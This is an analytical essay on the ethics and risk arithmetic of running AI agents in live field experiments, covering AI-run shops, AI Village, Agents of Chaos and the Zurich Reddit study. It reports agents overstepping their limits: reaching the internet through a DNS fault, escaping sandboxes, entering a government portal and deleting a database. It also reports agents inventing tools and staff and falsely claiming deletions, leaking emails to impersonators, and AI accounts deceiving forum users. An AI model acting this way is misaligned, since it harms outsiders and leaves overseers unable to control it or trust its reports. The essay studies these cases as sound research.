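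The closest baseline for an unreleased model is probably use by the developer's own staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes a stage before release in which OpenAI employees use a model with access to the internet and company systems. Researchers given access to such a model could ask how many hours staff had used it and what alerts the monitors had raised. Even a record with no alerts would come mostly from office work, which presumably involves fewer strangers than running a shop.

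Most field experiments so far have used public models, so this problem affects few of them. It could easily become more common. Andon Labs, for example, already tests models for developers before release and runs public shops, so it would only have to use an unreleased model in one of its shops.

### A model released three months later

Suppose researchers run an unreleased model for 800 agent-hours in June, and the developer starts selling it in September. Most accidents during the run would add to the total harm rather than bring later harm forward, because the run will not reduce the number of mistakes that customers' agents make in September.

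The run brings a harm forward if, for example, an agent publishes a new method of attack that criminals would otherwise have learned in September. Defenders then lose three months of preparation time, which can be valuable. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

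Early discovery can also lower the risk at release. Let E be the expected harm from the run, C the expected harm from customers' agents after release, and d the fraction of C that the run prevents:

marginal risk = E − d × C

The run prevents as much expected harm as it causes when d equals E / C. Suppose an hour of the experiment is 100 times as harmful as an hour of later commercial use, because the safeguards are unfinished. The experiment's 800 hours then carry as much expected harm as 80,000 commercial hours. If customers use the model for 40 million hours in its first week, the run offsets its own expected harm by preventing 0.2% of that week's harm.

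That is a low bar, but a run can miss it. The run has to reveal a fault that nobody would otherwise have found before September, and the developer has to fix it in time. If the fault would have caused a tenth of the first week's harm, the chance of both happening must be at least 2%. A run that tests something new might well reach 2%, but one that repeats the developer's own tests probably would not.

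Early findings can change a model's release, as they did with OpenAI's Astra. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence on Astra's hacking ability as preliminary. After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the company's critical threshold, and its *Path to Astra* announced stronger safeguards for the release. But these findings came from OpenAI's own evaluations, and a field experiment adds only the findings that such testing would have missed.

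Testing a model that never goes on sale can't protect future customers of that model. According to 日本時事新聞, the main model in the July break-in at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could fully test their hacking ability. What OpenAI learned may make its other models safer, but that benefit is less direct than fixing a product before its launch.

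### How long the gap lasts

An unreleased model has no commercial baseline until customers have used it for a while. A set-up without filters may never be sold, but once an open-weight model is equally capable, people can create something similar by removing its safeguards.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

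Kimi's weights came out 64 days after the first closed model at its level. That lag is more useful to an experimenter than the 93-day figure, which includes the 29 days that had passed since Kimi's weights came out. Raschka counts from public release, so a model that researchers borrow three months before its release would have no open-weight equivalent for about five months at Kimi's pace, or nearly nine at Ergo's.

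The delay is longer for hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160 on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, so Epoch AI put the gap in October at six to seven months. It cautions that some scores rest on only a few tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months using other models and tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

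These estimates do not show that the gap will soon close. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average overall lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. An experimenter who uses an unreleased model with strong hacking skills should therefore expect no open-weight model to match it for most of a year.

GLM-5.3 has already made one kind of unusual set-up more widely available. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models. Separately, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

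Criminals therefore gain little from an experiment with a similarly capable, unfiltered model. But GLM-5.3 is a poor baseline for accidents, because two models with the same hacking score can differ greatly in how likely they are to attack strangers.

### Rare events and the rule of three

Even an ordinary model with its usual safeguards may carry a risk too rare to appear in the record. If each run has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss, the expected loss is $100,000 per run. If each run also wastes $200 of strangers' time, the rare loss accounts for 99.8% of the expected harm.

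A loss of that size is possible when software spreads automatically. In 2017, attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The one-in-10,000 figure is only an illustration, and few field experiments give an agent a realistic way to cause damage on that scale. But a group needs evidence beyond a short run of successes to dismiss the possibility.

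Statisticians call the 3/n limit the rule of three. If the chance of an event in each run is p, the chance of n independent runs without it is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, the chance of 300 runs without the event is about 5%, so 300 clean runs give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20, which appears because 5% is one in 20.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the rate | Upper limit on expected loss per run, for a $1 billion event |
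|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | $100 million |
| 300 | 1% | $10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $100,000 |

After 300 clean runs, the true accident rate might be 1%, one in a billion or zero. The runs alone cannot distinguish these, so critics would be wrong to read these limits as estimates. Defenders would also be wrong to take the absence of accidents as proof that the expected loss is small, because even 30,000 clean runs would be consistent with an expected loss of nearly $100,000 per run.

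Losing the commercial baseline matters most for rare events, because commercial agents can complete 30,000 runs very quickly and a group testing an unreleased model would probably never complete that many. The group would do better to limit the damage the agent can do. A payment card with a $1,000 limit caps what the agent can spend on it, however rarely the agent misbehaves. The limit doesn't cover code that the agent publishes, so that needs a separate control, such as a person who reviews each release.

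### The UK institute's judgement on internet access

The rule of three also works only if the next run resembles the earlier ones, which may not be true with a new model. Something like this happened at AISI, whose cyber tests routinely allowed internet access, partly because a capable human attacker would have it. Staff had judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations of models, but the institute says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

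Earlier models' records can be badly misleading about a new model. If earlier models had completed 3,000 runs without acting against outsiders, the upper limit on their rate of doing so would have been 0.1%. Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs, more than 200 times that limit. The limit would still have been correct for the earlier models, but it would not have applied to Claude Mythos 5.

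The five models that behaved well in the same exercise had too few runs to be reassuring either. Even if their 44 runs were independent and the models equally safe, the rule of three would only put their rate of bad behavior below about 7%.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access in each case instead of allowing it by default. It is also giving its cyber ranges the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had, and adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. Field experimenters could similarly review an agent's permissions whenever they change its model. AI Village regularly adds new models, so a rule that worked for last year's agents may not work for this year's.

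### OpenAI's limits on research models

OpenAI went further and barred live internet access during the training of its most capable models. Campbell (2026) reported the change on October 23 in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, and OpenAI set out the wider policy on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The ban followed a second containment failure. On September 20, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent training on a search task exploited a fault in the system that translates website names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

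OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their sandboxes. OpenAI says they have found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. These attempts help the company fix weaknesses, but they are also a reason not to treat any sandbox as certain to hold.

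日本時事新聞 gives a third reason for OpenAI's stricter controls in research, besides unfinished safety training and larger set-ups: training involves many actions that no person checks individually. All three reasons could apply to a field experiment with an unreleased model.

The policy weakens the argument that researchers may put an unfinished model online because customers already use agents there. OpenAI sells many of those agents, but it does not accept this reasoning for its own training runs. The policy is not an argument against field experiments in general, because OpenAI still gives released models internet access and lets employees use unreleased models online after a safety review.

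### What release to millions changes

Defenders of field experiments reply, with good reason, that release gives a rare fault far more chances to cause harm than a short supervised run does. Suppose a fault makes an agent attempt something destructive once in 10,000 hours, and people or filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts. An 800-hour experiment has about an 8% chance of containing an attempt and less than a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. If customers run agents for a total of 40 million hours in a week, those agents would make about 4,000 attempts and cause serious harm about 40 times.

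Given the 8% chance of an attempt, the run would prevent an average of about three serious harms in the first week after release if researchers noticed the attempt and the developer fixed the fault beforehand. The run itself would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious harm. Such a short run is useful because attempts that people stop reveal a fault much more often than the fault does damage.

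The benefit shrinks if the developer would soon find the fault anyway. At 4,000 attempts a week, a developer that monitored its customers' agents well could see about 24 attempts in the first hour. If it stopped the problem within a day, there would be about six serious harms instead of 40 over the week. Preventing 8% of those six would still far outweigh the harm from the run, but a staged release could reduce the benefit further by exposing fewer people on that day.

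A short run is also a poor way to find faults that give no warning. If a serious accident happened once in a million hours with no failed attempts beforehand, the same 800 hours would have less than a 0.1% chance of detecting it, and could do so only by causing it. Seeing no accident might then make the developer more confident than it should be. Researchers could raise the chance of finding such a fault by removing safeguards or making the task harder, but this would also increase the danger to outsiders.

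Removing safeguards also weakens the defenders' reply. If the commercial version's filters would reliably stop the behaviour, the fault would not recur across commercial deployments, and the experiment has exposed strangers to a danger that customers would not have created. The reply is strongest when the agent has the model and safeguards that customers will soon receive and the fault depends on how real people respond. Researchers can count most other destructive attempts in a contained test, without putting outsiders at risk.

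## Controlled study and uncontrolled deployment as ways of learning

A short supervised run can expose a fault before millions of customers run into it. Defenders of field experiments argue more broadly that society needs open studies to learn how agents fail before uncontrolled use reveals it. For this to justify an experiment, four premises have to be true:

1. Companies and private users will deploy agents whether or not anyone experiments with them.
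2. Commercial use reveals some hazards late, privately or only by doing harm.
3. Closed tests miss some of the same hazards.
4. Field experiments find these hazards in time, and somebody acts on the findings.

Most of the dispute should be about whether anyone acts on an experiment's findings. If nobody fixes the hazard an experiment reveals, the experiment has added risk without preventing any harm.

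### The defenders' own case

Andon Labs explained its San Francisco shop in a blog post that appeared on April 9, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The founders argued that this future was coming regardless and said they hoped to measure "how much autonomy an A.I. can responsibly hold", as quoted in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*. According to Blooloop, the company guarantees its shop workers' pay and legal protection for now. Some of the urgency comes from its expectation that people "will not be able to stay in the loop" and that it will then be unable to keep such promises.

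On its Y Combinator jobs page, Andon Labs predicts that by 2027 models will be useful without the software companies now build around them, apart from safety protocols. If so, there is little time to learn how unsupervised agents treat suppliers and staff. But the company's business plan is based on this prediction, so its founders are not neutral about it.

Daniel Kokotajlo made a less business-focused case for AI Village in *my pitch for the ai village*, written early in the project. He pledged $100,000 and guessed that AI safety funders should give the project about $4 million a year. He disclosed that the Village was in significant part his idea.

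An ordinary benchmark gives an agent a task that a person has already defined and narrowed. The Village's agents must work out what a vague goal requires, and they can ask people for help, as deployed agents can. Kokotajlo thinks this makes the Village more likely to reveal abilities and habits that nobody thought to test for. By the time he wrote, its agents had raised about $2,000 for charity and drawn 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, after failing to book a venue. He wrote that most of the agents' plans failed because the agents did not realise the limits of their abilities.

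Kokotajlo also wants the public to watch the Village. Benchmark scores mean little to most people, but anyone can see the difference between pictures that successive versions of an image generator made from the same prompt. He hopes the Village will make agents' progress as easy to see.

### Technology as a social experiment

In "An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology" (2016), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to readily judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is then a social experiment, even if its makers don't call it one, because some of its effects appear only once people use it. Laboratory tests reduce the uncertainty but cannot remove it, since the effects also depend on how users, bystanders and institutions respond.

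The spread of commercial agents to tens of millions of people is also an experiment by this definition, and a far larger one than AI Village. Stopping every research project would leave the larger experiment running, with fewer people recording what happens. This is probably the best philosophical support for the defenders' argument.

It does not excuse any particular research project, however. Van de Poel sets out sixteen conditions for experimenting responsibly, including monitoring the effects, containing the risks as far as is reasonable, increasing the scale deliberately, and being able and willing to stop. Field experimenters often meet these conditions better than a company that releases a product to everyone at once. But he also requires that there be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, which is harder for them to meet.

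In later work, van de Poel distinguishes learning about a technology's impacts from learning about the institutions and the moral norms that should govern it. Andon Labs claims that its Stockholm café provides some of this moral learning. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said the café was meant to show what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people. A simulated café could hardly show how a barista feels about taking orders from an agent, although interviews with people already working under scheduling software might show some of this.

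### Whether agents would arrive anyway

Businesses are widely expected to keep using agents to write code and handle office work, but Andon Labs' claim is about businesses that an agent runs. These are still rare, and Andon Labs' own work may make them common sooner.

In its April statement, the company denied any wish to build a chain of AI-run shops. Five months later it opened its Pion platform to outside firms. According to Slashdot, Pion gives an agent email, a phone, banking, a browser and secure computers. A shopkeeper who might have needed a year to assemble these tools can now join a waiting list for them. Pion may well produce useful experiments, but the company is supplying the tools for a future of AI-run shops, so it can't treat that future as wholly independent of its actions.

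The results so far may have the opposite effect, since an owner who reads about them may decide to wait a few years. An SFGate reporter quoted on Slashdot found no other customers in the shop on a sunny September afternoon, and reported that Luna's original $100,000 was down to $60,000. Landymore reports that the Stockholm café, which runs on Google's Gemini, took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. The agent had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It is unclear whether the publicity delays AI-run businesses more than the platform hastens them.

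### What companies and incident reports reveal

Commercial use can reveal hazards late. *An OpenAI agent reached Canberra as AI oversight emerges* (Linford, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics without authorisation in June. Australia did not hear of it for months. The case shows that the company holding the agent's records may not promptly tell the people affected. Customers also discover faults by being harmed by them, as Jason Lemkin did when Replit's agent deleted a live database.

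Critics can answer that AI developers should publish what they privately know, since they already hold records of far more activity than any experiment will produce. Anthropic's published usage figures show that a company can share such data in aggregate, though it often cannot see whether a person checked an action. A rule requiring developers to report intrusions within days would have helped Australia more than another field experiment.

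Developers' records have gaps, though, even when the developer is willing to share them. A log records that an agent sent an email, but usually not whether the recipient welcomed it, believed it or lost time because of it. A researcher who tracks the people an agent contacts can ask them about these effects.

Entries in public incident databases can also be muddled, as the OECD's entry on Andon Market is. The OECD's monitor collects AI incidents from the news and describes them with the help of AI. The title of its *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) continues "Leading to Financial Losses". But the shop was losing money anyway, mainly, according to SFGate, because its revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the AI. And according to the conversation logs, Andon Labs staff prompted the dismissal and carried it out. The experiment's detailed records help to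 correct this entry, but most commercial incidents have no such public records, so their entries are harder to check.

### What seven vending machines showed

Defenders of field experiments who claim that closed tests miss hazards need examples of faults that appeared only outside such tests. The most detailed candidates come from Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) on its seven office vending machines, which sold more than $14,000 of goods. Agents running on six models chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and took requests over Slack, a workplace messaging service.

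Besides following the conversations, the staff sent the agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals. They also gave the agents a place for notes and monitored it, though they told the agents it was private.

No agent made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from the staff. The agents' main fault was eagerness to please. One sold a customer a thousand $50 credits at $1 each, then let the customer pay the $1,000 bill with those same credits. In a similar promotion, an agent accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. When someone asked whether it could afford this, it calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

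Agents also invented things to satisfy people. One agent running on GPT-5 described a program that filled Amazon shopping carts for a person to approve, and listed the program's settings. The program did not exist, but the agent kept claiming it did when a staff member challenged it. Another agent named four imaginary colleagues who it said had checked its prices.

Andon Labs also observed what it calls escalation, in which agents write to each other in increasingly dramatic language. When staff were slow to handle some refunds, one supervising agent wrote of a "nuclear" payment apocalypse and created many pointless tasks. The company saw no agent refuse to be shut down or try to collect sensitive information about customers.

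A closed test could have shown most of this. Simulated customers can ask for a Cybertruck, and a tester can check whether an agent's supposed tool exists without involving the public. Escalation mostly happened between agents, with no customer involved. The company's own simulation, Vending-Bench, also runs long enough for slow-growing faults to appear. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) gives the length of the current version as 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks in the comparison.

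Real customers tried to trick the agents several times a day at most sites. In one attempt, somebody created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The impersonation worked because the agent could see only the name on a message, but the order never went through because a person had to approve every purchase. A tester could have tried the same thing in a simulation, but would have had to think of it first.

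The machines are therefore evidence that testers' imagination is limited. They are much weaker evidence for a public release, because the customers were office workers who knew they were dealing with an AI agent, and many of them enjoyed trying to break it.

### Two weeks of deliberate attacks

*Agents of Chaos* used the same kind of ingenuity more systematically. Shapira and colleagues built six agents with OpenClaw, four on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them unrestricted command-line access. Twenty researchers attacked the agents for two weeks, and the paper describes eleven failures and five attempts that the agents withstood.

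Several failures concerned whom an agent should obey. A researcher who did not own the agent invented an urgent deadline and obtained a list of 124 emails, and then the contents of nine that were unrelated to the request. In another case, the team planted a fictional owner's Social Security number, bank details and medical information in a mailbox. The agent refused a direct request for the number but disclosed everything when the same person asked for the whole email.

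Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures occur. They reason that a single counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, while showing that it is robust takes much more evidence. A study that only looks for vulnerabilities can therefore be small, which helps limit its risk. The team found at least ten significant security breaches in two weeks, whereas showing that such breaches are rare would take thousands of runs without one.

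The study provides less evidence about agents that nobody directs. People started most of the agents' actions, and OpenClaw's features for acting on a schedule often failed. Even after the team repaired those features, the agents rarely started new work without instructions.

Ordinary company logs would probably not have revealed the leaks of private email. A model's developer can see that someone asked for a list of messages, but cannot easily tell whether that person owned the mailbox. The logs also would not have shown that an email was still on the server after an agent claimed to have deleted it, which the agent's owner discovered by checking.

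A closed test could have found both faults. *Agents of Chaos* was nearly a closed test itself, since it used isolated machines and fictional secrets. Contact with outsiders produced a few surprises, such as an unknown person's agent putting one of the study's six agents on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. But volunteers got the agents to leak information. The study is therefore good evidence for testing agents with real tools and real people, but weak evidence for releasing them among strangers.

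### Simulations and volunteers

Some builders of agents have chosen simulation because they thought a live release was wrong. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes a simulation of an agent that had to earn money to survive, chosen because trying this in the real world seemed irresponsible. A language model played the outside world, answering the agent's commands, web searches, emails and bitcoin payments. It remembered its earlier answers, so that a sent email would later appear in the agent's mailbox. Even read-only access to the internet was ruled out, in case the agent leaked information.

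Such a simulation can show what an agent attempts, but a model writes the replies, so they are poor evidence of how people would respond. A simulated Rob Pike, for example, might have replied graciously to the Village's agents, although probably nobody needed a field experiment to learn that famous programmers dislike unsolicited email. Some models also behave differently when they detect a simulation.

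Using volunteers solves part of this problem but can make an experiment less realistic. A commenter on Kokotajlo's pitch complained that people in AI safety circles were helping the Village's agents, which made the agents' successes less informative. The commenter's venue, Lighthaven, had declined to host the agents' event partly because holding it there "felt more fake" than using a mainstream venue. Andon Labs similarly concedes that having so many people try to trick its agents makes its experiments somewhat less true to life.

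Researchers could recruit people who have no special interest in AI and agree to receive messages from agents at some unspecified time over the next few months. By the time a message arrived, many would have stopped expecting it. Their surprise would be close enough to a stranger's to answer most questions about emails and orders, though not identical. The method would work less well for a shop on a public street, where researchers also want to see who walks in.

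### Who acted on the findings

For each of five findings, the table gives an estimate of what other methods would have shown and lists what is publicly known to have changed.

| Finding | Closed test | Company logs | Known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd discounts | Yes, with persistent simulated customers | Yes, in the shop's accounts | Anthropic gave its shop agent better tools |
| Invented tools and staff | Yes | Only if someone checks the claims | None outside the experiments |
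| Impersonation by copying a name | Yes, if a tester thinks of it | Hard to spot | Andon Labs apparently changed its link to Slack |
| Private emails given to a stranger | Yes, with volunteers | Hard to spot | None known |
| Forgotten orders and shop rules | Probably, in a long simulation | Yes, in the shop's records | Staff told the agent to search its memory |

The known changes, including AI Village's rule on contacting strangers, were all made within the experiments. Making an experiment safer is welcome, but it cannot justify running the experiment, because the harm it prevents would not have existed without the experiment.

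The same faults have also recurred. Andon Labs described its agents' inability to refuse discounts in August 2025, and by that December reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* had talked another of its vending machines into giving away its entire stock. Six months after the trick with the copied Slack profile, Shapira and colleagues found that people could impersonate an OpenClaw agent's owner. In May 2026 Hanna Petersson blamed the café's strange orders on the agent forgetting what it had already bought. The Next Web recounts that in August Luna had to be reminded of an attendance policy it had written.

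This does not prove that the earlier findings were ignored. Different people built these systems, and some of the faults lie in the models, which only their developers can retrain. In 2026 a later vending agent, Vendo, rejected a forged letter from Fortune's journalists, which suggests some improvement, though better models may explain it even if the experiments contributed nothing. Still, if a fault recurs within the company that first described it, discovering the same fault again is unlikely to help much.

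*Agents of Chaos* could also inform policy. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on agents' identity, authorisation and security, which are the subjects of several failures in the paper. The initiative started too early for the paper to have caused it, but its staff could use the findings.

### Findings that make agents more capable

People may also act on a finding in ways the researchers did not want. In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic found that its shop agent handed out discount codes on request and gave away a tungsten cube. It thought the agent had probably lacked the right tools. For the second phase, Anthropic added a customer record system, improved the agent's web search and introduced another agent as chief executive. These changes were a sensible response to the shop's losses, but they also brought Anthropic closer to an agent that can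 run a business alone.

Commenters on Kokotajlo's pitch raised this problem in general terms. One argued that tests of what AI can do are harmful unless their makers stop AI companies from practising on them. Another cited ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures whose contest helped start the deep learning boom. Kokotajlo agreed that helping capabilities researchers was the main way the Village could do more harm than good. He replied that the same objection applies to METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities, and asked whether he ought to suppress information about what AI can do. The first critic answered that sharing information was fine, but that a test companies could easily repeat and improve against was dangerous.

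By that standard, AI Village is a poor target because its goals keep changing and it produces no single score. Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench is a much better target because it is obvious what a developer would train for to rank higher.

The critics' fear of careless copycats is harder to assess. The owner of the OpenClaw agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer called the project a social experiment. That is the sort of imitation the critics had in mind, but nothing links it to the Village.

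A public experiment can also mislead its viewers. After months of watching, one commenter concluded that the Village's agents were so lovable that viewers would think AI was mostly harmless. Kokotajlo answered that if the Village makes people expect powerful AI to arrive later, that expectation may be correct. But he also worried that the Village understates what agents can do, partly because they never trained with the program that runs them. An experiment that makes a hazard look smaller than it is could delay action to address it.

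### When an experiment is worth its risk

The break-even for testing an unreleased model also works for commercial agents in general, and it helps to separate the chance of finding a hazard from the chance that somebody acts. Suppose a field experiment adds $20,000 of expected harm, and that a hazard in commercial agents will do $10 million of harm that somebody could avoid by acting early. Let f be the chance that the experiment finds the hazard, and a the chance that somebody then acts and prevents the harm. The experiment prevents more harm than it causes if:

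f × a × $10,000,000 > $20,000

Dividing both sides by $10 million gives f × a > 0.2%. The chance of action therefore has to exceed 4% if the chance of finding the hazard is 5%, and 20% if the chance of finding it is 1%.

An experiment has to meet only a low standard to be worthwhile because commercial use is so large. Defenders cite this scale to show that an experiment adds little risk, and it also makes a successful discovery more valuable.

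But f should include only discoveries that nobody would otherwise have made in time. Suppose the experiment has a 5% chance of finding the hazard, and there is a 10% chance that someone acts on the finding. The experiment then has a 0.5% chance of preventing the harm, which works out to $50,000 of harm prevented on average. If a study with volunteers would have found the hazard in four out of five of those cases, f falls to 1%, and the experiment prevents only $10,000 of expected harm, half of what it causes.

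Side effects can considerably raise the threshold for f × a. If AI-run businesses would do $1 million of avoidable harm a month and the experiment brings them forward by a week, it adds about $230,000 of harm. The total expected harm is then about $250,000, so f × a has to exceed 2.5%. Harm by imitators would raise the threshold further. If action would prevent only half of the $10 million, the threshold doubles.

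Researchers can change some of these numbers before they start, at little cost compared with a three-year lease on a shop. Having a person approve outgoing messages might cut the expected harm from $20,000 to $2,000, which would lower the original bar to 0.02%. If a developer agrees to investigate the experiment's findings and publish what it changed, the chance that it acts on them could rise from a few per cent to perhaps a half.

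The choice of question matters at least as much. The first experiment in which an agent gave away its shop's stock may have taught developers something, but f is close to zero for the next shop where this happens, because the people who could fix the fault already know about it.

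## Consent, responsibility and the standard applied to experiments

The break-even calculation leaves out who bears an experiment's harm and who benefits from its findings. If an agent wastes $2,000 of strangers' time and the findings later save other people $50,000, the experiment passes, even though the strangers gain nothing and nobody asked for their consent.

In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) objects to Andon Labs' café because he thinks it unethical to take time from people who have not opted in. The café's agent applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. When the agent made a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison considers the café much worse than the thank-you email to Rob Pike.

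Yet people often impose small burdens on strangers without asking permission, for example by ringing a shop with a confused question. Most people put up with this because they do the same to others and because being open to strangers usually benefits them. This reasoning applies fairly well to the café's suppliers, who invite orders and get paid for them. Pike had not invited the contact and got nothing useful from it. He probably lost less time than a supplier did, but the lack of consent matters more in his case.

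Researchers have also long contacted people without their consent. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* traces such experiments in political science to the 1920s, when an investigator in Chicago sent voter registration information to randomly chosen districts. Few people would object to receiving this information, so an experiment can be acceptable without consent, though a small risk is not always enough to justify one.

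### Minimal risk when agents are everywhere

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) governs research that federal agencies conduct or support. A review board normally requires the subjects' informed consent. It may waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and the waiver would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. A risk is minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) has the same definition.

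This standard gives a puzzling result once agents are common in daily life. Suppose a small supplier used to receive one muddled order a year from a machine and now receives one a week. An experiment that sends another muddled order takes the same hour of the supplier's time in either case. A board might have called it an unusual nuisance before, but could now call it part of daily life and waive consent, in which case careless commercial use would have lowered the standard for researchers.

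CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* asks whose daily life the definition of minimal risk refers to. The separate US rule on research with prisoners specifies the daily lives of healthy persons. The University of Washington's *minimal risk* policy applies an "absolute" standard, which in research ethics usually means that the same standard applies to every subject, whatever their circumstances. Under such a standard, sending unwanted email to a famous programmer who already gets a hundred such emails a day is no more acceptable than sending it to anyone else. But the standard can change over time, because the average person is also getting more unwanted email.

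A board could prevent the drift by comparing every study with daily life in a fixed year, such as 2023. This resembles the pre-AI baseline that some developers use, but it would become outdated, since by 2035 people may mind a call from an agent no more than a text message. It seems better to count only the risks that people reasonably accept, rather than every risk they face. For example, many people encounter attempted fraud every week, but no board would let researchers commit even minor fraud against them.

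### When a stranger becomes a research subject

The US rule protects "human subjects", and a stranger who hears from an agent is not always one. A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them or intervening in their surroundings, or uses their identifiable private information. An email from a researcher's agent is presumably an interaction, so the harder question is whether the researchers are obtaining information about the recipient. The recipient is probably a subject if the researchers analyse the replies to learn how people react, but probably not if they study only what the agent wrote.

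AI Village's Christmas goal was close to this line because recipients had to confirm each act of kindness, so the result depended on information about them. Andon Labs would cross the line more clearly if it interviewed its baristas about working for an agent and published the results.

Under this definition, a research group can avoid the federal rule by learning less about the people it bothers, even though they lose just as much time. The rule also does not bind a start-up or charity that takes no federal money. Whether the law counts people as subjects is therefore a poor guide to whether researchers should have asked for their consent.

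### The Zurich persuasion study

In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich caused an outcry with a study that their university considered minimal risk. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that AI-powered accounts replied to 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Members award a "delta" to replies that persuade them.

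The program assigned each post at random to one of three methods. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, the reply also drew on a model's estimates of the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the program generated 16 replies, and another model selected one through a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

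The team had 478 observations after excluding posts that had since disappeared. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two, 13% to 25% and 12% to 23%, overlap almost completely, so profiling the users, probably the most intrusive part of the study, had no clear benefit.

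The researchers argued that earlier studies relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed. In a note quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they added that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify it.

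The forum's moderators found that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to iAfrica, the instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, said that deceiving people without consent was not low risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. The moderators said they gladly help researchers who ask first. They also said that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its members.

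The university first replied that the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress, though it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit's chief legal officer, quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish. The university said that its ethics committee's assessments were not binding, and that the committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed some of the committee's recommendations. Swissinfo reported that a data protection official was also concerned about the profiling.

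Willison wants a person to approve any agent action that affects outsiders. The Zurich team reviewed every comment, but people still objected. A reviewer can catch a false or cruel message but can't consent on the recipient's behalf.

One Retraction Watch reader suggested that the team could have defended the study by showing that the forum was already full of equally bad automated manipulation. Pointing to existing commercial agents to defend an agent experiment is the same kind of argument. A second reader replied that outsiders have no right to decide that a community is too rotten for its rules to matter. This reply is persuasive because people who break a forum's rules don't thereby give others permission to break them.

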